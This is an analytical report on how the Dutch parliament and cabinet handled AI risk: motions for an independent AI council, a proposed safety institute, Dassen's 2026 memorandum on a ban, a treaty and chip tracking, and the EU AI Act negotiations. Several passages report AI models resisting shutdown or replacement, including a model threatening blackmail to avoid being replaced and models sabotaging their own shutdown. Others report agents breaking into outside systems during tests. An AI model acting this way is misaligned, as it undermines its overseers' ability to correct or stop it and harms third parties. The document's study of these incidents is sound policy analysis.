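| Supervisor, such as the EU's AI Office | Enforces the law | Can take a model off the market | Can act on a danger once somebody has found it |

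A council can have influence without formal power, because a minister who rejects its public warning may have to defend that decision in the House. But it depends on what companies publish or choose to tell it. Testers can examine models themselves, as the British AI Security Institute does with SandboxEscapeBench. However, they need access to a model, preferably before its release, and the company that made it can refuse if no law requires it to cooperate.

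### The coordination centre

The idea of a centre came from the Scientific Council for Government Policy. In its 2021 report *Opgave AI*, the council judged the government's AI policy inadequate and recommended a "policy infrastructure", starting with a coordination centre. In *Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga* (2023; 26 643, no. 996), the two MPs asked the government to adopt and carry out this recommendation and to inform the House of progress soon.

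According to the preamble, policy departments, supervisors and implementing agencies would use the centre to meet regularly, learn from each other and pool their knowledge. The centre could also identify opportunities and risks and help prepare a broader legislative agenda. Warning of risks was therefore only one of several tasks, and the motion did not call for an independent centre, so one staffed entirely by civil servants would have satisfied it.

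The House rejected the motion on 4 April 2023, as Adriaansens had advised. The VVD and D66 voted against it, but within seven months two of their members, Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz, tabled a motion that cited the same recommendation.

### The "rapid response team"

On 6 September 2023, Van Huffelen wrote in NRC that she was going to work on a "rapid response team". It would consist of experts from inside and outside government who could track the newest technologies, respond quickly and preferably look ahead.

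On 18 October, in a two-minute debate on digital government, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski asked the government "to set up such an independent team" by the first quarter of 2024 (no. 1075). The team was to use existing multidisciplinary working groups as much as possible. According to the preamble, the United States, Canada, Spain, France, Germany and Belgium had had a central advisory structure for some time.

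The deadline made this motion firmer than most of the House's requests on AI. Its demand for independence was weaker than it looks, because Van Huffelen's description allowed officials on the team and the motion encouraged reusing existing groups. A minister could therefore have renamed an existing working group and reported the motion as carried out.

The House probably adopted motion no. 1075 as well as the 2025 motion. VU Amsterdam's *Broad coalition of experts calls on establishing an independent AI Council* (2026) refers to "motions", in the plural, that the House had already adopted for an independent body, and no. 996 had failed.

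In its reply, the cabinet turned from a rapid team to an advisory council, which it discussed in its January 2024 paper on generative AI. GroenLinks-PvdA wanted this council to serve as a centre of expertise and asked what powers it would have and which subjects it would cover. The party added that the debate on values and ethics in applying AI belonged in the House. That division is sensible because experts can say how likely they think a loss of control is, but how much of that risk the country should accept is a political question.

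In September 2024, well after the motion's deadline, Beljaarts was still promising the House the results of a study on the council.

### The AI council of 2025

A year later, Kathmann and Six Dijkstra made the most direct request (no. 1403), asking the government "to set up an AI council of independent experts" to advise proactively on the opportunities and risks of AI. They wrote that the government had "a blind spot" for AI and that an independent council could point out new trends, opportunities and risks sooner.

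The word "proactively" matters because a council that has to wait for a minister's question can warn only about things the minister has already thought of. The motion sets no deadline, budget or legal basis. It also does not define the risks, so the council could have studied extinction or loss of control, or only AI in schools and hospitals.

State Secretary Van Marum advised against the motion. The House adopted it anyway, on 2 October 2025 according to the letter that the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties sent on 9 December (no. 1441). In the letter Van Marum explained that several institutions already advised the government on AI:

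- the Scientific Council for Government Policy;
- the Social and Economic Council;
- the Cyber Security Council;
- the government's economic and social research bureaus, the CPB and SCP;
- the Court of Audit.

Van Marum did not want new structures that would overlap or get in each other's way. Adriaansens had made much the same objection to the coordination centre in 2023.

The argument has some force, because a small country has a limited number of AI experts and they can't sit on every council. But the reports Van Marum cited as examples were about work and social cohesion, which the bodies that wrote them normally study. An adviser on employment has no particular reason to study whether people can still switch off an AI system. The Scientific Council for Government Policy was also an awkward example, since it had itself recommended a new structure four years earlier.

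To carry out the motion, Van Marum turned to the NDS Council, which had recently started work. It advises on the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy (NDS), a joint plan of national, provincial and local government, the water authorities and public service agencies. The council consists of outside experts from business and science and some members from government, each of whom leads on one of the strategy's priorities, such as AI. Van Marum thought the council could advise well on AI and connect it with digital resilience and autonomy.

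This falls well short of what the motion asked for. A government member who leads on AI helps to advise on the government's own AI policy, so the council as a whole is not independent. The council also has other work. In the same letter, Van Marum planned to ask it about a single digital service for government IT. And a council that advises on a strategy naturally starts from what the strategy contains, so it is less likely to find the government's blind spots.

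Van Marum's letter does not name the council's members or give the council a specific task on catastrophic risk or loss of control. It also does not specify whether the council may publish a warning without being asked.

### The professors' petition

On 21 January 2026, during negotiations for a new coalition, VU Amsterdam announced a petition to Rianne Letschert, the *informateur*, who explores which parties can govern together and on what terms. Marleen Huysman, of the university's KIN Center for Digital Innovation, had started it with other AI experts. More than fifty professors and other experts signed it. They wanted the coalition agreement to include an independent AI council, and they too wrote of a "blind spot".

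The petition was far more specific than the motion. The council it proposed would have a basis in law and give structural advice on legislation and policy. Its members would come from education, academia and civil society. It would consult companies but give them no seats, to avoid conflicts of interest. It would also bring together its counterparts from other EU countries.

A council set up by law would be harder for a later cabinet to abolish or ignore than one created by ministerial decision. The signatories' rule on company seats would also set the council apart from the NDS Council, which includes experts from business. The drawback is that the companies hold much of what outsiders need to know about the most capable models, and a council that only consults them learns only what they are willing to share.

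Catastrophic risk was not among the petition's priorities for 2026. The signatories proposed that the council start with:

- regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out innovations within the legal framework;
- Dutch autonomy in technology;
- the effects of AI on the courts, health care and education.

The petition's signatories asked for proactive advice on risks in general, so the council could have taken up loss of control later. But someone would have had to put it on the agenda, and nothing in the petition suggests that the signatories intended to.

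Letschert became education minister in Rob Jetten's minority government. Despite the petition, Dassen had to repeat the House's request for a council in June 2026.

The new cabinet did create a new council in July, the independent Productivity Council, chaired by Pauline van der Meer Mohr, as Nieuws.nl's *Nieuwe Productiviteitsraad moet economie productiever maken* (2026) reports. Its subjects include AI, innovation, education and the burden of regulation. Its purpose is to make the economy grow faster, so it will probably treat AI mainly as something companies should use more. Van Marum's worry about overlap would have applied to this council too, although a different cabinet set it up.

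### An institute to test models

None of the motions for a centre, a team or a council asked for a body that tests AI models. That idea reached the cabinet in other ways, including through the written questions of 2026, and it has made more progress in a few months than the AI council did in three years.

On 17 September, Prime Minister Jetten responded favourably when Dassen proposed an AI safety institute. The study announced by Van Weel and Aerdts was due to end that month. According to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026), Jetten would prefer to set up the institute with countries such as France, the United Kingdom and Germany, which already have one. The article mentions no motion.

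Sharing an institute would make sense, because testers are scarce and a company is more likely to open its models to several large countries than to the Netherlands alone. But it would take longer to negotiate, and the partners would have to agree on who may see the results.

Seven weeks later, on 6 November, the cabinet sent the House its AI vision, which said that the changes AI could bring were "already well under way" (Kabinet, 2026). But the cabinet was more cautious than its prime minister had been. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the cabinet was still exploring whether to set up an institute and expected an advisory report in December.

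The vision provided no money for it either. Its only funding was €120 million for Dutch participation in a European AI project, which the cabinet had already set aside in September. Dassen called the plan "a toothless tiger".

The institute's remit is just as uncertain. IO+'s *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (2026) describes the institute's purpose as spotting and dealing with new risks in time, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. An institute that tested only for such misuse could miss behaviour like that of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in. The same testers could look for both, but they would need different tests and a cabinet that wanted the results.

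IO+ also reports that the public will be able to discuss the opportunities and limits of AI through a government website in 2027 and 2028. Neither IO+ nor Gore-Langton mentions an AI council among the cabinet's plans.

For now, the Netherlands has only the EU's AI Office and its own AI validation team, which cannot force companies to give access to their models. A Dutch law to implement the AI Act will not fill this gap. *Advies conceptwetsvoorstel uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (Raad voor de rechtspraak, 2026), the judiciary council's advice of 15 July on the draft bill, describes market supervision by designated national authorities. These authorities would check whether AI on the Dutch market complies with the Act, which is different from testing a new frontier model for signs that people could lose control of it.

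Senator Nicolaï asked the cabinet in September 2026 which Dutch and European bodies could detect, investigate, limit and, if necessary, immediately end a threat from an autonomous AI system. Even if the Netherlands set up a council and a testing institute, they would mainly help detect and investigate such a threat. To limit or end it, a body would need legal power over the company or the computers involved, and none of the House's three motions included that.

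## What did the 2026 Volt memorandum propose, and how did the cabinet respond?

On 16 June 2026 Aerdts told the V-100 participants that there was no limit at which AI development is banned. Two days later Laurens Dassen published an initiative memorandum calling for such a limit. He wants a worldwide ban on the most dangerous AI, a treaty to uphold it and a way to track the chips that AI runs on. In September the cabinet replied that it too expected AI's impact to keep growing. In November it named several "middle powers" it wants to work with on AI. This resembles one of Dassen's proposals, but the cabinet's reasons seem to be mainly economic.

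Dassen submitted *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie* (36 974, no. 2) to the House on 25 June with a one-sentence cover letter, *Geleidende brief* (Dassen, 2026). In the memorandum, Dassen makes seventeen proposals and asks the House to agree to put them to the minister. Most concern jobs, privacy, dependence on American companies or investment in European AI.

### Sixty-nine motions

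Dassen begins by criticising the House for an "alarming lack of urgency". As evidence, he counted the AI motions in Parlis, the parliamentary information system, as of 15 May 2026. In recent years members had tabled about 25 a year, just over 0.5% of all motions. They had tabled 916 motions on asylum in the same period.

His chart covers 69 AI motions. Forty are mainly about opportunities and usually ask for more AI in schools, hospitals and government. Seven of those forty ask for looser rules. The other 29 motions express some concern about what AI could do to society, but only eight of them ask the government to regulate AI.

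The chart does not name the motions, so readers cannot check how Dassen sorted them or see how many concerned loss of control. The motions on safety research (no. 986) and on losing control of AI (no. 1160) presumably belong to the 21 that express concern without asking for regulation, since the first asked for research and the second for an overview and a strategy. The yearly figure also looks slightly high, because three motions in 2022 and 25 in each of the next three years would make 78 by the end of 2025, already more than the chart contains.

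Dassen wrongly writes that members tabled the first motion on AI only in 2022. Kees Verhoeven of D66 and Mustafa Amhaouch of the CDA had tabled one in 2018. Dassen might have searched for too narrow a keyword. The mistake makes the House look about four years slower to notice AI than it was, but one extra motion hardly changes the comparison with asylum or the balance between opportunities and regulation.

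Dassen also counted words in the Jetten cabinet's coalition agreement. The Dutch term for artificial intelligence occurs twice, once in a passage on how the government handles information and once in a passage on AI's opportunities, while asylum comes up 31 times. This is weaker evidence, because a government can plan a good deal of AI policy under headings such as "digitalisation".

### Why Dassen expects people to lose control

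The memorandum contains a longer argument about loss of control than any of the House's motions on AI. Dassen starts with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude organise an executive's mailbox in a closed test environment. The emails revealed that the executive was having an affair and planned to replace Claude with another system. Claude threatened to expose the affair if the executive went ahead with the replacement.

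Dassen argues that Claude had not malfunctioned but, while pursuing its task, had developed a further goal that nobody had given it, self-preservation. He illustrates this with an AI system that counts potatoes in a factory. The system can count only while it is running, so avoiding a shutdown becomes part of the job, however harmless the job is. He asks what would happen if people tried to switch off a system that ran the power grid, the financial markets or national defence.

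An emergency button would not necessarily help. Dassen cites research by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish in which eight of the thirteen language models tested tried to sabotage their own shutdown. He attributes this to a drive to survive, but his potato example suggests more simply that a model trained to finish its task may remove whatever would interrupt it, including the off switch. The cause makes little difference to the person at the switch, but it matters for the remedy, because developers may find it easier to train a model to accept interruption than to remove a general drive to survive.

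These were staged tests, and in June 2026 it was reasonable to argue that models behave differently in real use. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which became public over the following two and a half months, also began as tests, but the models entered the systems of real organisations.

Some of Dassen's technical explanation is weaker. He partly blames recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, for the fact that nobody can properly see what happens inside the newest models. But models were already opaque when people did all the work of building them, because training sets billions of numerical values that no programmer chooses. Self-improvement could make the problem worse, since people would understand less about how a model was made.

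Elsewhere Dassen argues that the technology "is not necessarily the enemy" and that the danger lies with the small group of people who own it. This is close to the security services' view in 2024 that intentions matter more than technology. Dassen proposes a public seat on company boards, which might help if the owners are the problem. The risk of losing control of a system calls for different policies, because a system could escape its makers' control even under a well-meaning board.

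### A coalition, a ban and a treaty

Dassen wants the cabinet to lead in forming a coalition of middle-sized countries that would agree on what companies may develop. He fears a race to the bottom in which developers move to whichever country regulates least. He argues that middle-sized countries are a good place to start because they have an interest in keeping AI within limits and are not competing for the largest share of the AI market. They could later use their cooperation to bring in larger countries such as the United States and China.

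The coalition's only sanction would be to ban the production and sale of prohibited technologies in its members' markets. This could put real pressure on companies, especially if the whole European Union, with its 450 million consumers, took part. But it would not affect a company that built a prohibited model in California and used it only in its own laboratory. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they broke into other organisations' systems. To prevent that kind of accident, the coalition would need the country where the laboratory is located to join.

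Dassen describes what the ban should cover in several ways. His list of proposals refers to AI that poses too great a risk to "human dignity". His explanation refers to AI whose risks are too great for it to be in the interest of society worldwide, and mentions permanent harm to humanity. A mass surveillance system could violate human dignity without endangering anybody's control over AI, while a capable research model might endanger that control without violating human dignity. Diplomats would need a test they could apply to a particular model, based for example on what it can do or how much computing power was used to train it, but Dassen does not supply one.

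In the chapter on the economy he goes further and writes that governments should hold back AI development when policy cannot keep up with research. That would amount to a conditional pause, and by his own account the condition is already met. He does not include such a pause among the seventeen proposals. He also wants stricter rules for general systems that could disrupt society, while sparing specialised systems such as those for cancer research. This distinction is useful because most of the benefits he describes come from specialised AI and most of the dangers from general models.

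Ideally, Dassen wants the coalition to bring about a non-proliferation treaty, with the EU among the leading group. His model is the 1968 nuclear treaty, which lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, while the other members promise not to acquire any and accept inspections. In return, those members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate on disarmament.

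The inspections are the most useful part of the comparison, and the rest fits less well. A treaty that closely followed the nuclear model would let the countries with the most advanced AI keep it and stop others from catching up. That is almost the reverse of what Dassen wants for Europe, and the danger would remain in the countries where it is now greatest. He describes a treaty under which nobody develops the most dangerous systems any further, which is closer to a general ban like the one on biological weapons. That would be fairer, but the United States and China would have to give up more.

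### Tracking the chips

Dassen argues that states will limit their own AI only if they can check that others are doing the same. Software is easy to hide, so he proposes checking the hardware. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of advanced chips, and nobody can make those chips without the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

He describes several layers of control:

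- a register that records where high-end AI chips are and who controls them;
- export rules that block access for some buyers and attach conditions on verification for others;
- sensors and network monitors at data centres, or security functions built into the chips, to detect whether a large cluster is running undeclared activities.

International inspectors could then compare what a country declares with what its data centres are doing, much as they do at nuclear sites. Dassen asks the cabinet only to start a research programme with ASML and to encourage investors to discuss such a mechanism with scientists and companies. He expects this to open up a market worth several hundred billion euros, but does not explain where the figure comes from.

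This is the most original of his proposals and the one the Netherlands is best placed to pursue, though ASML has less influence than it appears to. The company makes the machines that manufacturers such as TSMC use to produce chips designed by companies such as Nvidia. ASML knows who buys its machines but cannot add a security function to other companies' chips. The Dutch government can refuse export licences for the machines or attach conditions to them, but this affects future factories, not the chips already in data centres.

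This kind of verification also measures the amount of computing, which is an imperfect guide to danger. An inspector could discover a secret training run but would learn little about whether people can control the resulting model. Small models could escape notice. A chip register would also not have prevented a case that Dassen himself reports, in which ethical hackers at the security company Hadrian used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to find many weaknesses in Dutch government systems for a few cents.

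### What the Netherlands could do alone

Most of these proposals need other countries. Dassen adds two measures, criminal liability and compulsory insurance, that the Netherlands could largely introduce itself.

| Proposal | What the Netherlands could do alone | What would depend on others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coalition | Invite countries, draft terms and host talks | Enough members to matter to companies |
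| Ban | Argue for it; EU law probably leaves little room for a national one | The EU, and the countries where the laboratories are |
| Non-proliferation treaty | Propose it | Above all the United States and China |
| Verification of chips | Fund research with ASML; set conditions for exporting its machines | Chip designers, manufacturers and owners of data centres |
| Criminal liability | Change the law and give prosecutors more money | Help from other countries in prosecuting people abroad |
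| Compulsory insurance | Require it of AI companies active in the Netherlands | Insurers willing to offer cover |

Dassen argues that large companies treat fines under the AI Act as an ordinary cost. He wants to place the most serious AI offences in the Economic Offences Act. Prosecutors could then use article 51 of the Criminal Code to charge the people who ordered or directed an offence as well as the company. Executives and developers would be personally liable if they deliberately endangered society by ignoring safety rules.

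The prospect of prison could influence an executive more than a fine that shareholders pay. But a prosecutor would still have to show that someone broke a rule. The AI Act does not forbid training any general-purpose model, however capable, so the criminal law would not forbid it either. It would also be hard to prove that a developer "deliberately" took the risk when, as in the Hugging Face case, the agents chose methods nobody had intended.

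The insurance would depend on safety tests, reporting and data sharing, as it does in aviation, nuclear energy and offshore drilling. A company that performed badly in tests would pay a higher premium, which would put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. This could work well for accidents whose damage an insurer can estimate and pay for. It gives much less protection against the worst outcomes, because nobody could claim after human extinction and a premium cannot reflect damage large enough to bankrupt the insurer.

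Dassen regrets that the code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models no longer explicitly protects whistleblowers or requires developers to make explicit decisions on whether to go ahead. Both measures bear directly on catastrophic risk, but neither is among his four demands for reforming the AI Act. Those demands concern the classification of high-risk uses, relief for start-ups, civil liability and energy consumption.

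He also writes that official institutes with a mandate should test powerful models before release, instead of leaving this to companies. None of the seventeen proposals would create such an institute. The memorandum proposes an expert AI council, which could advise but would not test anything. Dassen addressed this gap in September, when he proposed a safety institute to Prime Minister Jetten.

### The cabinet's answers

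The cabinet replied on 25 September, exactly three months after Dassen had submitted the memorandum. *Reactie op de initiatiefnota ‘Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI’* (2026) opens by thanking Dassen for drawing attention to the subject and agreeing that AI's impact on the economy and society will only increase. The cabinet wanted the country to benefit from AI's opportunities and also to "keep a grip" on its impact.

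The 2024 motion also used the word "grip", but its preamble was about losing grip on advanced autonomous systems. Keeping a grip on AI's impact can mean retraining workers or removing fake videos, which a government can do without any control over the systems.

Dassen had already raised several of his themes in the committee debate of 25 June, the day he submitted the memorandum, and Aerdts answered in writing on 30 June. Together, these answers, the V-100 letter and the AI vision show where the cabinet stood on some of the proposals.

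| Dassen's proposal | The cabinet's position | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on the most dangerous AI | There is no limit at which AI development is banned; the AI Act forbids some systems | 16 June |
| European AI summit | No need for an emergency summit | 30 June |
| Only European AI for critical government services | Generally reluctant to favour European suppliers, but a targeted preference may suit cloud services and AI | 30 June |
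| Public investment in AI without a duty to earn the money back | The new national investment institution must make a positive return, though below market rates if necessary; undecided for the new agency for disruptive innovation | 30 June |
| Coalition of middle-sized countries | Wants to work with "middle powers", including Canada and Japan | 6 November |

Dassen had also asked for an AI council of ministers, separate from the council of experts in his memorandum, so that the cabinet could act faster. Aerdts did not want the new council because a ministerial taskforce on prosperity and the business climate already dealt with AI. That may avoid duplication, but a taskforce on those subjects is unlikely to discuss loss of control. Aerdts added that the cabinet was reviewing how best to secure technical knowledge of AI within government, and promised a letter after the summer on what AI meant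 for competitiveness and national security.

The letter of 30 June also contains a disagreement between Dassen and Aerdts about where the danger lies. Dassen treated Mythos as an example of a class of models that need stricter rules. Aerdts held to the position of 1 June that Mythos was not a special case. If she is right, a ban aimed at a few famous models would soon be out of date. A rule based on what a model can do would avoid this, because it would apply to open models as soon as they reached the same level.

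Aerdts also wrote that nobody could determine the actual impact of models such as Mythos while technical details remained unpublished. This supports Dassen's demand for official testing, because a government that cannot assess a model from public information must either get access to it or rely on the company.

Other party leaders had begun to take up the subject in the days before the reply. During the general debate on 16 September, CDA leader Henri Bontenbal supported Dassen's idea of looking seriously at new rules for AI, according to Nieuws.nl's *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI* (2026). Jetten responded favourably to the idea of a safety institute the next day.

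EenVandaag's *AI doet steeds meer uit zichzelf* (2026), a report from the day after the cabinet's reply, says that politicians in The Hague had dismissed Dassen's worries. That is too strong, since Bontenbal and Jetten both partly sided with him. The report was prompted by news that OpenAI models had tried to break into American government websites without instructions from their developers. Dassen told the programme that AI had to be at the top of the political agenda and that he still saw too little urgency in the cabinet.

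### Control and risk in the AI vision

The cabinet opened its 28-page AI vision of 6 November, "Choosing AI for everyone", by writing that AI's "rapid and disruptive" development could profoundly change society, the economy, the labour market, government and national security. It added that the choices made now would determine how much influence the Netherlands kept over the technology. This opening is stronger than the plan to "follow developments closely" in the generative AI paper of January 2024.

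According to IO+, the vision has three pillars: responsible development and use, access to advanced technology and security, and steering the transition in line with public values. The cabinet warns of a growing threat from hackers who misuse AI and from disinformation. Its remedies are a digital resilience programme and Prometheus, an initiative for AI-driven cybersecurity. The cabinet also acknowledges that not everything technically possible is desirable for society, and relies on the AI Act to set the limits.

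Neither IO+ nor Gore-Langton mentions extinction, or systems that people can no longer correct or stop. Two short news articles could easily have left out a paragraph of the vision on these subjects, but probably not a chapter. The risks they do report come from people who use AI against others. In that respect the vision seems closer to the security services' 2024 analysis than to the questions members of both chambers had asked since the break-ins.

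The vision is mostly about using AI and depending less on others for it. The cabinet chose five sectors where it sees the best opportunities: health care, energy, food production, security and high-tech industry. Gore-Langton reports that Aerdts did say, when presenting the vision, that the country had to choose where to lead and where to set limits. In the two articles, those limits concern how people use AI, and neither article mentions a worldwide limit on development.

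The cabinet's response comes closest to Dassen's proposed coalition in its passage on international partners. The cabinet wants to work with other EU countries and with "middle powers", naming Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Dassen wanted such countries to agree on what nobody may build, but Gore-Langton does not report that the cabinet shares this aim. The cabinet also wants "stable and predictable relations" with the United States and China, and it has joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips, computing power and AI infrastructure. These contacts could still be useful for Dassen's purpose. Pax Silica would be a natural place to discuss how to track chips, although its American leadership would make it hard to agree on limits that Washington opposed.

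The vision also includes ASML as a "unique asset in the global AI stack". IO+ connects this with "open strategic autonomy", which means having enough knowledge and capacity of one's own to keep access to crucial technology and make independent choices. Dassen would use ASML to check whether other countries keep their promises. These two uses could conflict, because making verification a condition for buying ASML's machines may give customers another reason to look for a different supplier.

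On the same day, the cabinet sent the House a separate letter, *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026). It responded to the AI Deltaplan and to *Europe2031*, a report that sketches what might happen if Europe's AI strategy is too timid or falls behind. According to the cabinet, both argue that the Netherlands and Europe must act now to stay in charge of their own future. Being in charge here means being independent of other powers. Frontier models of its own would make Europe more independent, but it could lose control of them just as an American company could lose control of its own.

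### Liability in the budget debate

Three days after the vision appeared, Dassen returned to one of his proposals at a committee meeting on the 2027 budget of the Ministry of Economic Affairs. In *Motie van het lid Dassen over een juridisch kader voor de aansprakelijkheid* (37 020 XIII, no. 32), Dassen (2026) asked the government to draw up "a legal framework" to clarify who can be held liable when AI models cause economic and social damage. Members can table motions at such a meeting, but the full House votes on them later.

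The preamble begins by describing loss of control without using the term. It notes that AI models increasingly take autonomous decisions "without permission or authorisation", possibly with far-reaching consequences. It then calls Dutch criminal law on AI and liability inadequate and argues that people must not become victims of unclear rules.

The motion's request is milder than the memorandum. It does not mention criminal law, personal liability for executives or the Economic Offences Act, so the government could meet it with rules on civil damages alone, or might even try to do so with a letter explaining the existing law. The motion also sets no deadline. But its modest text is easier for other parties to support, and it covers a case the memorandum left open, in which a model does harm although nobody deliberately broke a safety rule.

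"Economic and social damage" is also a broad category. Dassen had complained in the memorandum that European product liability rules cover only personal injury, physical damage and loss of data, and leave out discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss. A Dutch framework could try to fill those gaps within the limits of EU law. It would have to settle whether the developer, the company that deployed the model or the user pays when a model acts without permission. A developer that expected to pay would have a reason to test more thoroughly before release, and perhaps to keep its test environments properly closed.

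By early December 2026, there was no sign that a committee had held a *notaoverleg* on the memorandum or that the House had voted on any of its seventeen proposals. The coalition, the ban, the treaty and the plan for verifying chips therefore remained one member's proposals, which no House majority had asked the cabinet to carry out.

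## Did the House change the Dutch position in the European Union?

In 2023 the Netherlands supported legal duties for the makers of the most powerful AI models, while France, Germany and Italy resisted them. This probably matters more for loss of control over AI than any other Dutch position in Brussels, but the cabinet does not seem to have needed a motion from the House to adopt it. The House more visibly influenced the Dutch position on a related subject, the algorithms that select what people see on social media. In 2025 it voted narrowly against asking for a pause in the AI Act. In the summer of 2026 Dassen tried to get Europe's leaders to meet about AI.

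### Before a minister leaves for Brussels

Ministers from the member states negotiate and vote on EU laws in the Council of the European Union. Those responsible for digital policy meet there as the Telecom Council. Before each meeting, the Dutch minister sends the House an annotated agenda listing the subjects and the position the Netherlands intends to take. Members can respond with written questions or in a committee debate, and they can submit motions in the two-minute debate that may follow.

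House committees have to debate the agendas of European meetings quickly. Adriaansens sent the agenda for the meeting of 2 June 2023 on 26 May, and two committees debated it with her and Van Huffelen on 30 May, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023).

A minister can also ignore what the House wants. Leijten had asked the cabinet in a motion not to agree to the Council's position on a European digital identity. The cabinet agreed to it anyway in December 2022, and Van Huffelen had to defend that decision in a special debate in February. The protest may still have helped, as the Netherlands pressed in later talks for an explicit ban on trading in people's identity data, and the final deal included one.

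The House has less influence once a law reaches the trilogue, the final negotiations between the Council, the European Parliament and the European Commission. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency negotiates there for all the member states. The AI Act was already in trilogue, under Spain's presidency, when Adriaansens (2023), in *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, warned the House on 6 October that the Netherlands had only limited direct influence on the compromise texts at this stage. The presidency could also trade one subject for another.

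### Rules for the largest models

In December 2022 the cabinet told parliament that it favoured common European duties for high-risk AI, according to a letter in the records of the Eerste Kamer. High-risk status depends on what a system is for, but people can use a model like GPT-4 for almost anything. The negotiators called such a model a "foundation model" and called a product built on it, such as ChatGPT, a "general-purpose AI system".

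The parties to the talks disagreed about which of the two to regulate and how strictly.

| Who | When | Rules for general-purpose AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission | April 2021 | None in its original proposal |
| Council | December 2022 | Requirements for systems that people can put to high-risk uses, with details to follow later |
| European Parliament | June 2023 | Direct duties for makers of foundation models, such as reducing risks |
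| France, Germany and Italy | November 2023 | Self-regulation of foundation models through codes of conduct |
| The Netherlands | December 2023 | Legal duties for makers of foundation models, with strong European supervision |

In her letter of October 2023, Adriaansens argued that some general-purpose systems were risky whatever people used them for, because they could help spread disinformation or write harmful code. The cabinet therefore wanted the Act itself to include at least one requirement for these systems. It had also joined several other countries in calling for European-level supervision of AI with a "systemic impact".

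Two weeks later the cabinet's position sounded softer. The PVV had asked it to side with Germany, which had circulated its own paper in September. The party thought it was much too early to restrict these techniques by law, and feared that any restriction would slow innovation. In the exchange published by the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet did not say whether it agreed with Germany. It repeated that complex systems should have to meet requirements, but its examples included compulsory self-regulation through codes of conduct as well as external audits and checks by supervisors. It also thought the maker of a specific product could sometimes reduce risks more effectively than the maker of the underlying model.

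On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against rules for foundation models in the Act, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. They preferred a code of conduct. Van Huffelen first responded cautiously, telling Computable that the Netherlands would find out what other ideas existed in Europe and compare them with its own position. But the core of that position was already that foundation models carried inherent risks and that the Act should impose duties on their makers.

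On 27 November, D66 asked the cabinet to promise that the Netherlands would still consider self-regulation through codes insufficient. The SP also asked what the cabinet thought of the three countries' position. The cabinet's answer of 1 December, published by the Tweede Kamer, was the clearest Dutch statement of the negotiation. The cabinet wanted transparency requirements for all foundation models. It also preferred to have a duty to analyse and reduce risks, at least for larger models that could cause "systemic risks", including risks to public safety and human rights. It said codes alone were not enough, but could spell out the legal requirements if a strong enforcement mechanism backed them.

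### Did the House ask for this?

No motion that the cabinet reported on in these papers asked for duties on foundation models. The House did give the Dutch negotiators other instructions, and Adriaansens accounted for four of them in October 2023:

| Motion | Subject of the request | What the Netherlands did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz (26 643, no. 835) | Human rights | Helped to strengthen the risk analysis for makers of high-risk systems in the Council's text |
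| Leijten (21 501-33, no. 987) | Decisions that people can understand and check | Sought a duty for public bodies to inform people about high-risk AI; failed in the Council but kept trying |
| Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski (30 821, no. 185) | Watermarks on AI-generated material that draws on copyrighted work | Raised it with the Spanish presidency |
| Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz (30 821, no. 193) | A ban on disruptive recommendation algorithms | Supported a stricter classification, but not a ban |

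Even when the House adopts a motion, the cabinet may already hold the position it calls for. The cabinet told the SP that it had already been pressing for the duty to inform people when the House adopted Leijten's motion.

The questions from D66 and the SP probably made the cabinet state its view on foundation models more firmly in public. In October it had still listed compulsory self-regulation as an option, and by December it rejected reliance on codes alone. But Van Huffelen had described most of the position to Computable before D66 sent its questions, and D66 asked the Netherlands to maintain that position. The cabinet did so even after the general election of 22 November, which the PVV won.

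Events outside the House better explain the change in tone. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, negotiators seemed close to agreeing on a tiered approach after the trilogue of 24 October, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Spain presented a draft along these lines on 5 November. The cabinet could then support a specific plan instead of listing possible instruments. In the same month, OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and risked losing much of its staff. Van Huffelen said that the lack of transparency and the dependence on a few influential companies clearly showed the need for regulation.

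The final Act resembles what the cabinet wanted in December. It has legal duties for all general-purpose models, extra duties for those with systemic risk, codes of practice that set out these duties in detail, and European supervision. The Netherlands was on the side that prevailed, but this is weak evidence of Dutch influence, because the European Parliament also wanted binding rules and had far more power over the text.

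Fear of losing control of AI was not the cabinet's reason for taking this side either. The examples it gave in 2023 were disinformation and harmful code. It did not argue that the duty to reduce systemic risks would also cover existential risks until June 2024, when Volt asked about human extinction.

### What the companies told the cabinet

Motion no. 1002 asked the cabinet to talk with organisations about reducing AI's risks. The October letter also shows that the cabinet held these talks and reported on them, though later than the House had asked.

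On 23 August officials held a round table with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The companies said they were very aware of the risks, had their own principles and helped customers use AI safely. They compared an AI model to a hammer, which has many uses, and said several times that the risk lay mainly in the application rather than the model. Smaller developers had a separate meeting. The large companies named did not include OpenAI, whose GPT-4 the cabinet had used to explain what a foundation model was.

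If models were like hammers, as the companies argued, the EU would have little reason to regulate them at all. Germany made a similar argument that autumn. But unlike a hammer, a model can pursue a task by itself, and the break-ins of 2026 showed that it can choose a harmful method its user never asked for. The cabinet did not have that evidence in 2023, but it had already rejected the companies' conclusion when it wrote that some systems were risky in any context. The motion gave the companies a chance to put their case to the cabinet, but they did not persuade it on this subject.

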